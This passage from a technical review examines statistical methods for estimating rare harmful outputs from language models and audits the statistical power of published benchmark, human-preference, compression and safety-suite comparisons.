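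The comparison with ordinary sampling can't confirm the lowest estimates. At a probability of 1 in 10,000, the 10,000 reference answers contain one failure on average, so the reference value has a relative standard error of about 100%. Angell and colleagues also left out requests with no failures among the reference answers. A request with a true probability of 1 in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of being included, and if it is included, its reference value is at least ten times too high. Some of their estimates are far lower, including one of 5 in a trillion, and the experiment doesn't test whether these are right. Grading errors also matter more at such low values, because one false flag with a weight of 1 among 1,000 answers adds 0.1 percentage points to the estimate.

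Even an accurate estimate for one query is a poor guide to similar ones. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. For one request, the riskiest rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 from about 1 in a million to 19%. This is an extreme form of the correlation within prompts described earlier, so an evaluation still needs many different queries.

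The method requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models. It gives an estimate, not a valid upper bound, because the altered model may rarely write some kinds of harmful answer that the original can produce. An evaluator could use it to estimate the ratio between two conditions on the same query, with a separate sampler for each condition. For a ratio over many queries, the evaluator should average the estimated probabilities in each condition before dividing, so the riskiest queries would dominate the result.

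### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

If F(τ) is the share of queries whose risk of a harmful answer is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)^n. Angell and colleagues used this formula to predict the highest risk among unseen queries, and it worked well. But they split the rewordings at random into 30% for estimation and 70% for testing, so most requests probably had rewordings in both parts. Also, if F is the observed share, the formula gives new queries zero chance of exceeding the highest risk in the sample, because F(τ) is 1 at that risk.

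Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extended the estimate beyond the sample using extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in large samples. They start with the risk pᵢ of each tested query and convert it into a score:

ψᵢ = −ln(−ln pᵢ)

They then assume that, for high scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a score is a straight line:

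ln(share above ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores. Among n queries, the highest score should be near the level that a share of 1/n exceeds, so setting the share to 1/n gives the forecast:

ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a, and the highest risk is exp(−e^(−ψₙ))

The last line of the paper's derivation has the sign of b reversed. Under this formula, −ln(risk) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 typically has a risk of 0.01% and the riskiest in 1,000 has a risk of 0.1%. Then −ln(risk) falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9, and the forecast is 0.56% for 10,000 queries and 2.1% for 100,000. If the risk at 1,000 had been 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the forecast for 100,000 would have been 5.9%, nearly three times as high.

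Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models and their base versions, which had no safety training. To avoid generating millions of answers, they mostly defined a query's risk as the probability of one fixed harmful answer, which they could calculate directly. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

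The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and the remaining errors averaged at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. Larger samples improved accuracy, with 86% of forecasts within a factor of ten when 900 queries were used to forecast for 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when each query gets one answer, which is 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ). This chance can be high even if each query's risk is low. Forecasts from 1,000 queries for up to 500,000 were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 20.

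In a more realistic test, they generated at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked for a keyword. The average error in the highest risk was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. The error was small partly because the risks were much higher. Measuring a risk with 100 answers works only if the risk is around 1% or more, and a forecast can't miss a true value near 100% by as much as it can miss one near zero.

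The method requires either the probabilities of chosen answers or many runs of each query. Repeated runs add little to an estimate of the average failure rate, but they are essential here because the forecast depends on the differences between queries. The method doesn't give a confidence interval or a valid upper bound, and Jones and colleagues tested it only on new queries from the same source, over at most three orders of magnitude. Its average error is a factor of 20, so it can't detect a doubling of the failure rate unless the errors in the two conditions largely cancel, which nobody has shown.

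### Estimates from a model's internals

Some inputs are too hard for any search to find. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) give the example of a model that calculates SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function. Finding an input that produces a particular output is infeasible, but we can easily estimate the probability of that output by treating the function as random. Wu and Hilton call the general problem low-probability estimation, and they look for methods that use a model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally, instead of examples of failure.

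Their test used very small models, with one, two or four layers, and random strings of tokens as inputs. Each method had to estimate how often a given token would be the model's most likely next token. They measured these probabilities in about 4.3 billion runs, chose tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, and allowed each method about 65,000 runs. At the bottom of that range, the measured probability is based on about four occurrences.

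The main activation method splits each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones, but assumes that the two parts are independent. The method did better than ordinary sampling but worse than two versions of importance sampling that search for suitable inputs.

Later work showed that this ranking depends on how the estimates are scored. Wu and Hilton used a score that penalizes an estimate ten times too low about five times as heavily as one ten times too high. The score is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted every method's results using the true probabilities, which an evaluator wouldn't know. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* replaces it with a family of scores that stay finite at zero. For a true probability q and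 an estimate p, the penalty is

∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite, and α sets the balance between the penalties for overestimates and underestimates. With ε close to zero, α = 1.5 penalizes an overestimate and an underestimate equally when both are off by the same factor, and α = 2 gives Wu and Hilton's score.

The paper also introduces a new method, which breaks a very small probability into a product of larger ones. It starts with a population of activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them and repeats. If each step keeps half of the population, thirty steps reach a probability of about 1 in a billion. On the balanced score, this method was the best for the one-layer and four-layer models and about level with Wu and Hilton's activation method for the two-layer model. On the score that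 penalizes underestimates, Wu and Hilton's method did best because it tends to overestimate. The methods that search for inputs often found none that produced the rarest tokens, so they estimated the probability as zero.

All these methods need the model's weights, and none gives a valid upper bound. A method that tends to overestimate can still underestimate, and the new method samples from a fitted distribution of activations that may not match the real one. Ratios between the estimates are also unreliable. The older method overestimates most for the rarest events, so it would tend to push a ratio between two low rates towards 1, and the new method's errors vary widely between tokens.

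### Sampling rare text and proving a lower bound

Dorman and colleagues estimate how often a model produces unusual text in response to one prompt. Their example was an 8-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, and the rare event was a story that is very hard to read. The procedure cuts a story at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that favours harder text. In the long run, each story x appears with a probability proportional to

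p(x) × e^(−λφ(x))

Here p(x) is the probability the model assigns to x, φ(x) is the readability score, and λ sets how strongly the procedure favours extreme scores. Because the model writes the new endings, p(x) cancels from the acceptance rule and the final weights. The evaluator therefore needs only the model's text, not its parameters or token probabilities, as long as the model can continue a partial answer.

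This method used about as many generated tokens as ordinary sampling but reached scores with estimated probabilities orders of magnitude lower. However, doubling the number of steps changed some of the lowest estimates by nearly 100%, so Dorman and colleagues consider them accurate only to an order of magnitude. That is too imprecise to detect a doubling in probability, and the bootstrap intervals aren't valid upper bounds.

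The method also works poorly with a pass-or-fail score. Until the first failure, every answer has the same score, so the scores can't guide the search toward a failure. Dorman and colleagues recommend a smoother score that rises as an answer gets closer to failing, but a failure with no such rise before it would still be hard to find.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* instead proves a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. It searches for harmful answers and adds up the model's exact probabilities of giving them. Each run produces only one answer, so if the grader is right, the total can't exceed the true probability, even if the search misses most harmful answers. The method requires token probabilities, and the search also uses the model's activations.

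For one request to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the search proved that the failure probability was at least 4 in 10 million. The upper bound still came from ordinary sampling and the Clopper–Pearson interval, and was 5.2% with the same number of generated tokens. If both conditions of a comparison had these bounds, the ratio of their failure rates could be anywhere from about 0.000008 to 120,000.

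## How well powered published comparisons are

Several studies have checked whether published comparisons of language systems were large enough to support their conclusions. Most of these studies looked at accuracy or human preferences, where neither outcome is rare, so comparisons of rare failures probably have less power than the results below suggest.

### The 2020 study of language-processing research

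The founding study is the 2020 paper by Card and colleagues. They estimate power by simulation, as described earlier, generating thousands of artificial datasets with an assumed effect and counting how often the planned test detects it in the right direction.

For two models that answer the same questions, the simulation needs two inputs: the difference in accuracy, and the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong. Suppose a new model is 2 percentage points more accurate than an old one and the two agree on 90% of the questions. The new model alone is then right on 6% of them, and the old model alone on 4%. McNemar's test detects this improvement only about 25% of the time with 500 questions, and nearly 80% of the time with 2,000.

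Card and colleagues had to predict both inputs to apply this method to real benchmarks. They fitted one regression to 119 accuracy comparisons from 14 papers that used GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, to predict how much a new model improves on the best earlier one. They fitted a second regression to the answers of ten strong models to predict how often two models agree. They did the same for SQuAD 2.0, a reading test. The gains below are in percentage points.

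| Test | Questions | Smallest gain detectable with 80% power | Average claimed gain | Predicted next gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 | −1.17 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 | 1.11 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.55 | 1.31 | 0.69 |
| MNLI (matched) | 9,796 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.12 |
| MNLI (mismatched) | 9,847 | 0.68 | 1.29 | 0.34 |
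| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 8,862 | 0.56 | 2.23 | 0.53 |

The average claimed gain on the three smallest tests was well below the smallest gain they could detect. The other six tests were large enough to detect the average past gain. But that average includes large early advances, such as BERT's, and gains shrink as scores approach 100%. QNLI was the only test where the predicted next gain was larger than the smallest detectable one. Card and colleagues suggest enlarging or retiring MRPC and SST-2.

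They also estimated the power of 57 past claims to have beaten the best earlier result, using the other comparisons to predict each claim's gain and the agreement between the two models. By this estimate, 46% of the claims had at least 80% power, and about 51% would have been significant. At least a quarter had power near 100%, and another quarter had power below about 41%. Most of the papers reported no significance test on the test set.

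A check on the SQuAD leaderboard supports the general approach. Card and colleagues used each model's validation results to predict the power of a comparison with the best earlier model. Of 143 submissions, 19 had at least 80% predicted power, and 14 of those were significantly better on the test set, compared with three of the other 124.

The 46% is still a rough figure. It comes from 14 papers about one benchmark, and the regression for gains explains only about 69% of their variance. It isn't an estimate for language research as a whole.

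Card and colleagues' result for machine translation rests on even less data. Researchers often report improvements of about one point in BLEU, which scores a translation by its overlap with a human one. To simulate such comparisons, Card and colleagues modelled how much the difference in BLEU changes when two systems swap their translations of one sentence, using variances from four English–German comparisons. They found that a typical test set of 2,000 sentences gives about 75% power to detect a difference of 1 point.

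Comparisons based on human ratings looked less well powered. Card and colleagues took 117 such comparisons from 41 papers at a 2019 conference. Each comparison used a rating scale to compare a new model with the best baseline. People rated 100 items or fewer in 69% of the comparisons and more than 200 in only 18%. The most common design had three ratings for each of 100 items. If raters and items vary as much as in most of the datasets that Card and colleagues examined, this design has adequate power only for differences of at least a fifth of the scale. Even with low variance, detecting a difference of a twentieth of the scale with 100 items takes ten or more ratings per item.

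These figures, too, depend on assumed variances, because papers rarely report how much raters differ. Card and colleagues estimated the variances from a few large datasets that happened to be available. Many papers also left out basic details, such as the number of ratings per item, which was missing for 34% of the comparisons.

### Why small studies exaggerate effects

A small study reaches significance only when the observed difference is large, so its significant results exaggerate small true effects. In Card and colleagues' example with 500 questions, the true gain is 2 points, but the significant results show an average gain of nearly 4. With 2,000 questions, the significant results exaggerate the gain by only about 10%. Statisticians call this exaggeration a Type M error, for magnitude. A Type S error is a significant result with the wrong sign.

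The earlier simulation for a failure-rate ratio shows the same errors if the researcher keeps only the significant results. The table gives the values that many such simulations would approach for a base rate of 0.1% and the exact test at the 5% level. These values were calculated directly from the Poisson distributions.

| True ratio | Trials per condition | Significant in the right direction | Median observed ratio when significant | Share of significant results in the wrong direction |
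|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,000 | 9% | 9 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 10,000 | 37% | 2.9 | Under 0.1% |
| 2 | 24,500 | 79% | 2.1 | Almost none |
| 1.2 | 3,000 | 1.3% | 9 | 22% |

With 3,000 trials per condition and a true doubling of the failure rate, the expected split is 6 failures to 3. A typical statistically significant experiment, however, has a split such as 9 to 1, which looks like a ninefold increase. In about 30% of the significant experiments, the reference condition has no failures, so the observed ratio is infinite.

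The last row has the same median, although the true increase is only a fifth. At this sample size, the observed ratio depends mostly on how large a difference the test requires for significance, and only slightly on the true ratio. More than one in five significant results also have the wrong direction. In those results, a condition that slightly raises the failure rate would appear to lower it sharply.

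If researchers publish only their significant results, these errors accumulate in the literature. One possible sign of such selection is that smaller studies report larger effects. Card and colleagues looked for this pattern in the human-rating comparisons and found only a very weak, nonsignificant correlation (p = 0.32). That is too little evidence to show selection or to rule it out.

### Gaps on leaderboards

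Leaderboards rank models by accuracy, often with gaps of a point or less between neighbours. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, tested the gaps between nine models using their accuracy on the 14,042 questions of the MMLU knowledge test, as reported in the Llama 3 paper. Nine models make 36 pairs, so Chandrahas corrected for 36 comparisons with Holm's method, which is less conservative than the Bonferroni correction. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant: 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points.

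All three gaps are borderline. Each would be significant on its own, with a p-value between about 0.017 and 0.03 by the usual normal approximation, but after the correction all three had a p-value of 0.065. The answers to individual questions weren't public, so Chandrahas rebuilt data from the published accuracies and compared the models as if they had answered different questions. A paired test would have more power, so Chandrahas calls three an upper bound on the number of non-significant gaps. That is right only if the questions are independent, but MMLU groups its questions by subject, and correcting for this could make more gaps non-significant.

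*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) used the answers to individual questions. One part compared five open models with each other on four tests, making 40 comparisons. The other compared models ranked next to each other in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 questions.

Kotawala calls a gap unresolved if the test has too few questions to detect a gap of that size with 80% power. An observed gap therefore counts as resolved only if it is at least 2.8 standard errors from zero (1.96 + 0.84), whereas ordinary significance requires only 1.96. By this standard, 11 of the 40 gaps were unresolved. They included all seven gaps of 2 points or less, four of the ten between 2 and 5 points, and none of the 23 larger ones. A Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons raised the number of unresolved gaps to 14.

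On MMLU-Pro, four of the nine gaps between neighbours were unresolved. Kotawala's figures imply that three of these also fail an ordinary significance test, but the fourth is about 2.7 standard errors from zero and easily passes, so an unresolved gap can still be statistically significant.

Kotawala then treated the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro as clusters, which raised the number of unresolved gaps from four to six. This correction had the largest effect on the comparison between the models ranked fourth and fifth, which were 6.6 points apart. Their gap came largely from particular subjects, so the design effect was 31.5, and the number of questions needed to detect the gap rose from 432 to 13,621, more than the test contains. Fourteen is a small number of clusters, but when Kotawala repeatedly resampled the subjects, five or six gaps were unresolved in 99.9% of the samples. The correction matters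 only for predicting which model would do better on new subjects.

### Claims that a compressed model matches the original

Developers often compress a model by storing its parameters with fewer bits, so that it costs less to run, and then claim that it performs as well as the original. Their evidence is usually a small difference in benchmark accuracy. They should instead choose a margin in advance, as in the non-inferiority tests described earlier, and show that the compressed model is neither worse nor better than the original by more than that margin. The usual check is whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin in both directions.

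Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 17 such claims from research papers, model cards and vendors' documentation, and found 16 eligible. None of the 16 stated a margin in advance, and none released the individual test answers behind the claim, so outsiders couldn't run a paired test. Five reported too little for Singh to judge their sample size.

For the other 11, Singh applied a margin of 2 percentage points and calculated the number of questions needed as

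n = d × ((1.645 + 0.842)/m)²

Here m is the margin and d is the share of questions on which exactly one of the two models is right. None of the 11 claims came with a value for d, so Singh estimated it from similar public comparisons. Only one claim was based on too few questions. The paper that introduced GPTQ, a compression method, used 1,838 questions and needed 2,010, but 1,838 would have been enough if d were 11.8% instead of the estimated 13%.

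This calculation is too lenient. It aims for 80% power assuming the two models are equally accurate, but the interval has to stay inside both ends of the margin, so 0.842 should be 1.282. That raises every required sample size by about 39%. Singh's numbers give only 60% power. The GPTQ paper would need about 2,780 questions, and any claim that exceeded its original requirement by less than 39% would also fall short.

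Singh also examined 1,707 public comparisons from two sources, each between a compressed model and its original on one test. The table shows what each could establish with a margin of 2 points.

| Source | Comparisons | Equivalent | Significantly different | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community versions of models from 2023 | 1,398 | 4.9% | 26.5% | 69.2% |
| One vendor's versions of Llama 3.1 | 309 | 17.2% | 6.1% | 77.7% |

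The percentages add up to slightly more than 100% because a difference can be both significant and smaller than the margin. Most comparisons were too small to show either equivalence or a difference. The 6.1% for the Llama models is hardly more than the 5% that could be false alarms if compression had no effect. These results are for individual tests, though, and a vendor who combined them might be able to support a stronger claim.

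Models with similar accuracy can also differ on many answers. In 145 of the 1,707 comparisons, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, and in 128 of those they were right on different questions. These differences cancel out in the average but still add to its variance, so the number of questions needed depends on how often the models disagree, not on how close their scores are.

Singh found a source of variation that calculations based on the number of questions leave out. The compression methods GPTQ and AWQ use a random sample of text to determine how to compress a model. Singh applied both to four models with five different samples and tested the results on two benchmarks. In five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, which method did better depended on the sample. More questions would make the comparison between two particular compressed models more precise, but determining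 which method is better in general requires more samples.

### Votes on which answer is better

Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking people which of two anonymous answers they prefer. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) calculated how many votes such comparisons need. If people prefer one model with probability ½ + δ and the evaluator ignores ties, 90% power at the 5% level takes about

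n = 2.63/δ²

A 60–40 preference therefore needs about 260 votes, and a 55–45 preference about 1,050.

Lee applied this formula to the 34 pairs of models in the Arena data with at least 200 votes. The median pair had a clear winner and needed 26 votes. Six pairs (17.6%) were closer than 60–40, and the median of those needed about 500 votes. The share of comparisons this close was 14.2% in a dataset of image preferences and 41% in a dataset of computer code.

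These shares measure how often comparisons are close, not how often they have too few votes. Each of the six Arena pairs had at least 200 votes, which may have been enough for some of them. The sample also leaves out pairs with few votes, and Lee notes that clear differences tend to attract more votes. According to the paper's abstract, most comparisons have small margins and need far more votes than people usually collect, but the median of 26 votes contradicts this for the Arena sample.

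Lee also asks whether evaluators could use fewer votes by choosing prompts more carefully. If differences between the models are spread over many kinds of prompt, Lee proves that no way of dividing the votes does substantially better than following the natural mix of prompts. If a few kinds of prompt show most of the difference, evaluators can identify them in a short first round and collect the remaining votes on those. This is similar to importance sampling, but it gives evidence that the models differ on some prompts rather than an estimate of how often people would prefer one model overall.

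### Safety test suites

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated the power of eight widely used suites of test prompts, most of them designed to provoke harmful answers. Kaur assumed that one model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and another to 0.5%, and simulated 8,000 comparisons for each suite. Power ranged from 14.9% to 59.3%. The table shows four of the suites and the upper bound on the failure rate that each could support after a test with no failures.

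| Suite | Prompts | Power to detect a halving from 1% | 95% upper bound after no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% | 1.2% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% | 0.75% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% | 0.57% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% | 0.14% |

Reaching 80% power takes about 4,670 prompts per model with a two-sided test. The percentages in the table come from a one-sided test, which needs only about 3,680. It is also a large-sample test, which is too lenient with so few failures. With 250 prompts per model, 3 failures against 0 counts as significant, although if the models were equally reliable, three failures would all fall on a given model 12.5% of the time. Most of the 14.9% comes from such cases. By direct calculation, the two-sided exact test would detect the halving only about 1.4% of the time with 250 prompts per model, and about 39% with 2,100.

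Kaur's figures for what each suite could detect depend on assumed failure rates, not rates measured on real models. If the higher rate is 8% instead of 1%, half of the suites have adequate power. The suites also measure different things. The 250 XSTest prompts are harmless and test whether a model refuses too often, while SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. Placing them on one scale is a simplification, as Kaur acknowledges, and is reasonable only because people cite all of them as evidence that a model is safe to release.

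The same suites are much better at bounding a failure rate. Seven of the eight have the 299 prompts needed to rule out a rate of 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed to rule out 0.1%. A model with a failure rate of 0.1% would pass all 520 AdvBench prompts 59% of the time.

Kaur also uses likelihood ratios to measure how much evidence a test with no failures provides. Zero failures on 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely if the failure rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, so this result is strong evidence for the lower rate. The same result is only about 1.3 times as likely if the rate is 0.05% as if it is 0.1%. These calculations assume independent prompts, but many suites contain prompts built from the same templates, so the real evidence is weaker.

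Published reports often leave out the numbers needed for any of these calculations. Kaur reviewed nine documents from leading AI companies and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of failures and prompts. In that result, from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, the failure rate can depend on whether one counts prompts or responses. The model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts, but Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt. The failure rate per prompt is 1.2%. If at least one response to each of the four prompts was a failure, the rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%.

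### Can pairing or pooling make up for small samples?

Comparing models on the same questions allows a paired test, which can raise power considerably. In Kotawala's 40 comparisons, an unpaired test needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one, and at most 5.4 times as many. Unpaired calculations can therefore overstate how many published comparisons were too small. Card and colleagues' GLUE estimates avoid this problem because they assume a paired test.

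Planners can also miscalculate how much pairing reduces the sample size. A common shortcut is to multiply the sample size from an unpaired calculator by 1 − r, where r is the correlation between the two models' answers. Some calculators report a number that already leaves out the variance of one model, and the shortcut then gives only half the sample needed. In Kotawala's example, the models have accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3. The comparison needs 1,028 questions, but the shortcut gives 515 with three of the five tools and formulas tested.

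For rare failures, pairing single runs usually saves much less, for the reasons given in an earlier section. In the best case for Kaur's example, the safer model fails only on prompts where the other model also fails. Every prompt on which the results differ then favours the safer model, and the exact test needs six such prompts to reach significance. An 80% chance of getting at least six requires about 1,580 prompts, which is about a third of 4,670 but three times the size of AdvBench.

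Small studies can also be useful in combination. Eight experiments with 3,000 trials per condition, each with a 9% chance of detecting a doubling of the failure rate from 0.1%, would together average about 72 failures, nearly the 74 that a single well-powered experiment would have. Analysing them together gives a power of almost 80%, provided that the true ratio is the same in each and that all eight are available. If only significant results were published, there would be a 47% chance that none of the eight appeared, and any that did would typically show a ratio of about nine.

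In *JudgeSense*, an example of pooling, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested whether 25 models used as graders give the same verdict when the instructions are reworded. To separate the effect of wording from ordinary randomness, they also repeated the original instructions and measured how much further agreement fell with the new wording. They covered four grading tasks and discarded results where a grader agreed with itself less than 90% of the time. Of the 87 remaining effects, 36 were smaller than the smallest effect the test could detect with 80% power.

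Rewording reduced agreement, averaged over graders, by about 18 percentage points for ratings of text coherence and by about 6 points for judgments of factual accuracy. Both reductions were significantly larger than the 2 points chosen as the smallest important effect. For the other two tasks, the reductions were 3 to 5 points, and there was not enough evidence to conclude that they exceeded 2 points.

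The 25 models used as graders came from only eight vendors, and one vendor supplied seven. Models from the same vendor probably share training data and methods, so Bellibatlu and colleagues treated them as a cluster. If they had counted every model as independent, all four tasks would have passed the test. Pooling models or benchmarks with a common origin therefore adds less evidence than pooling the same number of independent ones.

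### Power calculated from the observed effect

After a non-significant result, researchers sometimes calculate their study's power to detect the effect they observed. Card and colleagues point out that this only restates the p-value. If p is 0.05, the observed effect is 1.96 standard errors from zero, and the study has about 50% power to detect an effect that size. If p is higher, the calculated power is lower, so every non-significant result appears to come from an underpowered study, whether or not a real effect exists.

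Software can encourage this mistake. *NLPStatTest*, a toolkit by Zhu, Mak and colleagues (2020), offers two ways to estimate power after a test. One uses an effect size from earlier studies, which is legitimate because it doesn't depend on the new result. The other resamples the observed data, so it treats the observed effect as the true one.

Some of the audits above come close to the same problem. Kotawala's measure is the squared test statistic divided by 7.85, and Kotawala acknowledges that for a single pair it contains no more information than the p-value. It shows how large a benchmark must be to reliably detect a gap of the observed size, which is useful for designing the next benchmark but doesn't make a significant result less significant.

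A result can be smaller than its own minimum detectable effect and still be statistically significant, so Bellibatlu and colleagues go too far in calling all such results uninformative. They report that 68 of the 87 results were significant after a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 10%. Only 51 were above their minimum detectable effect, so at least 17 of the other 36 were significant.

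Card and colleagues' estimate for the 57 GLUE claims largely avoids this circularity because it predicts each gain from other comparisons. Based on these predicted gains, 46% of the claims had adequate power. When Card and colleagues instead used the gain that each paper had observed, only about 37% of the claims exceeded the smallest detectable gain.
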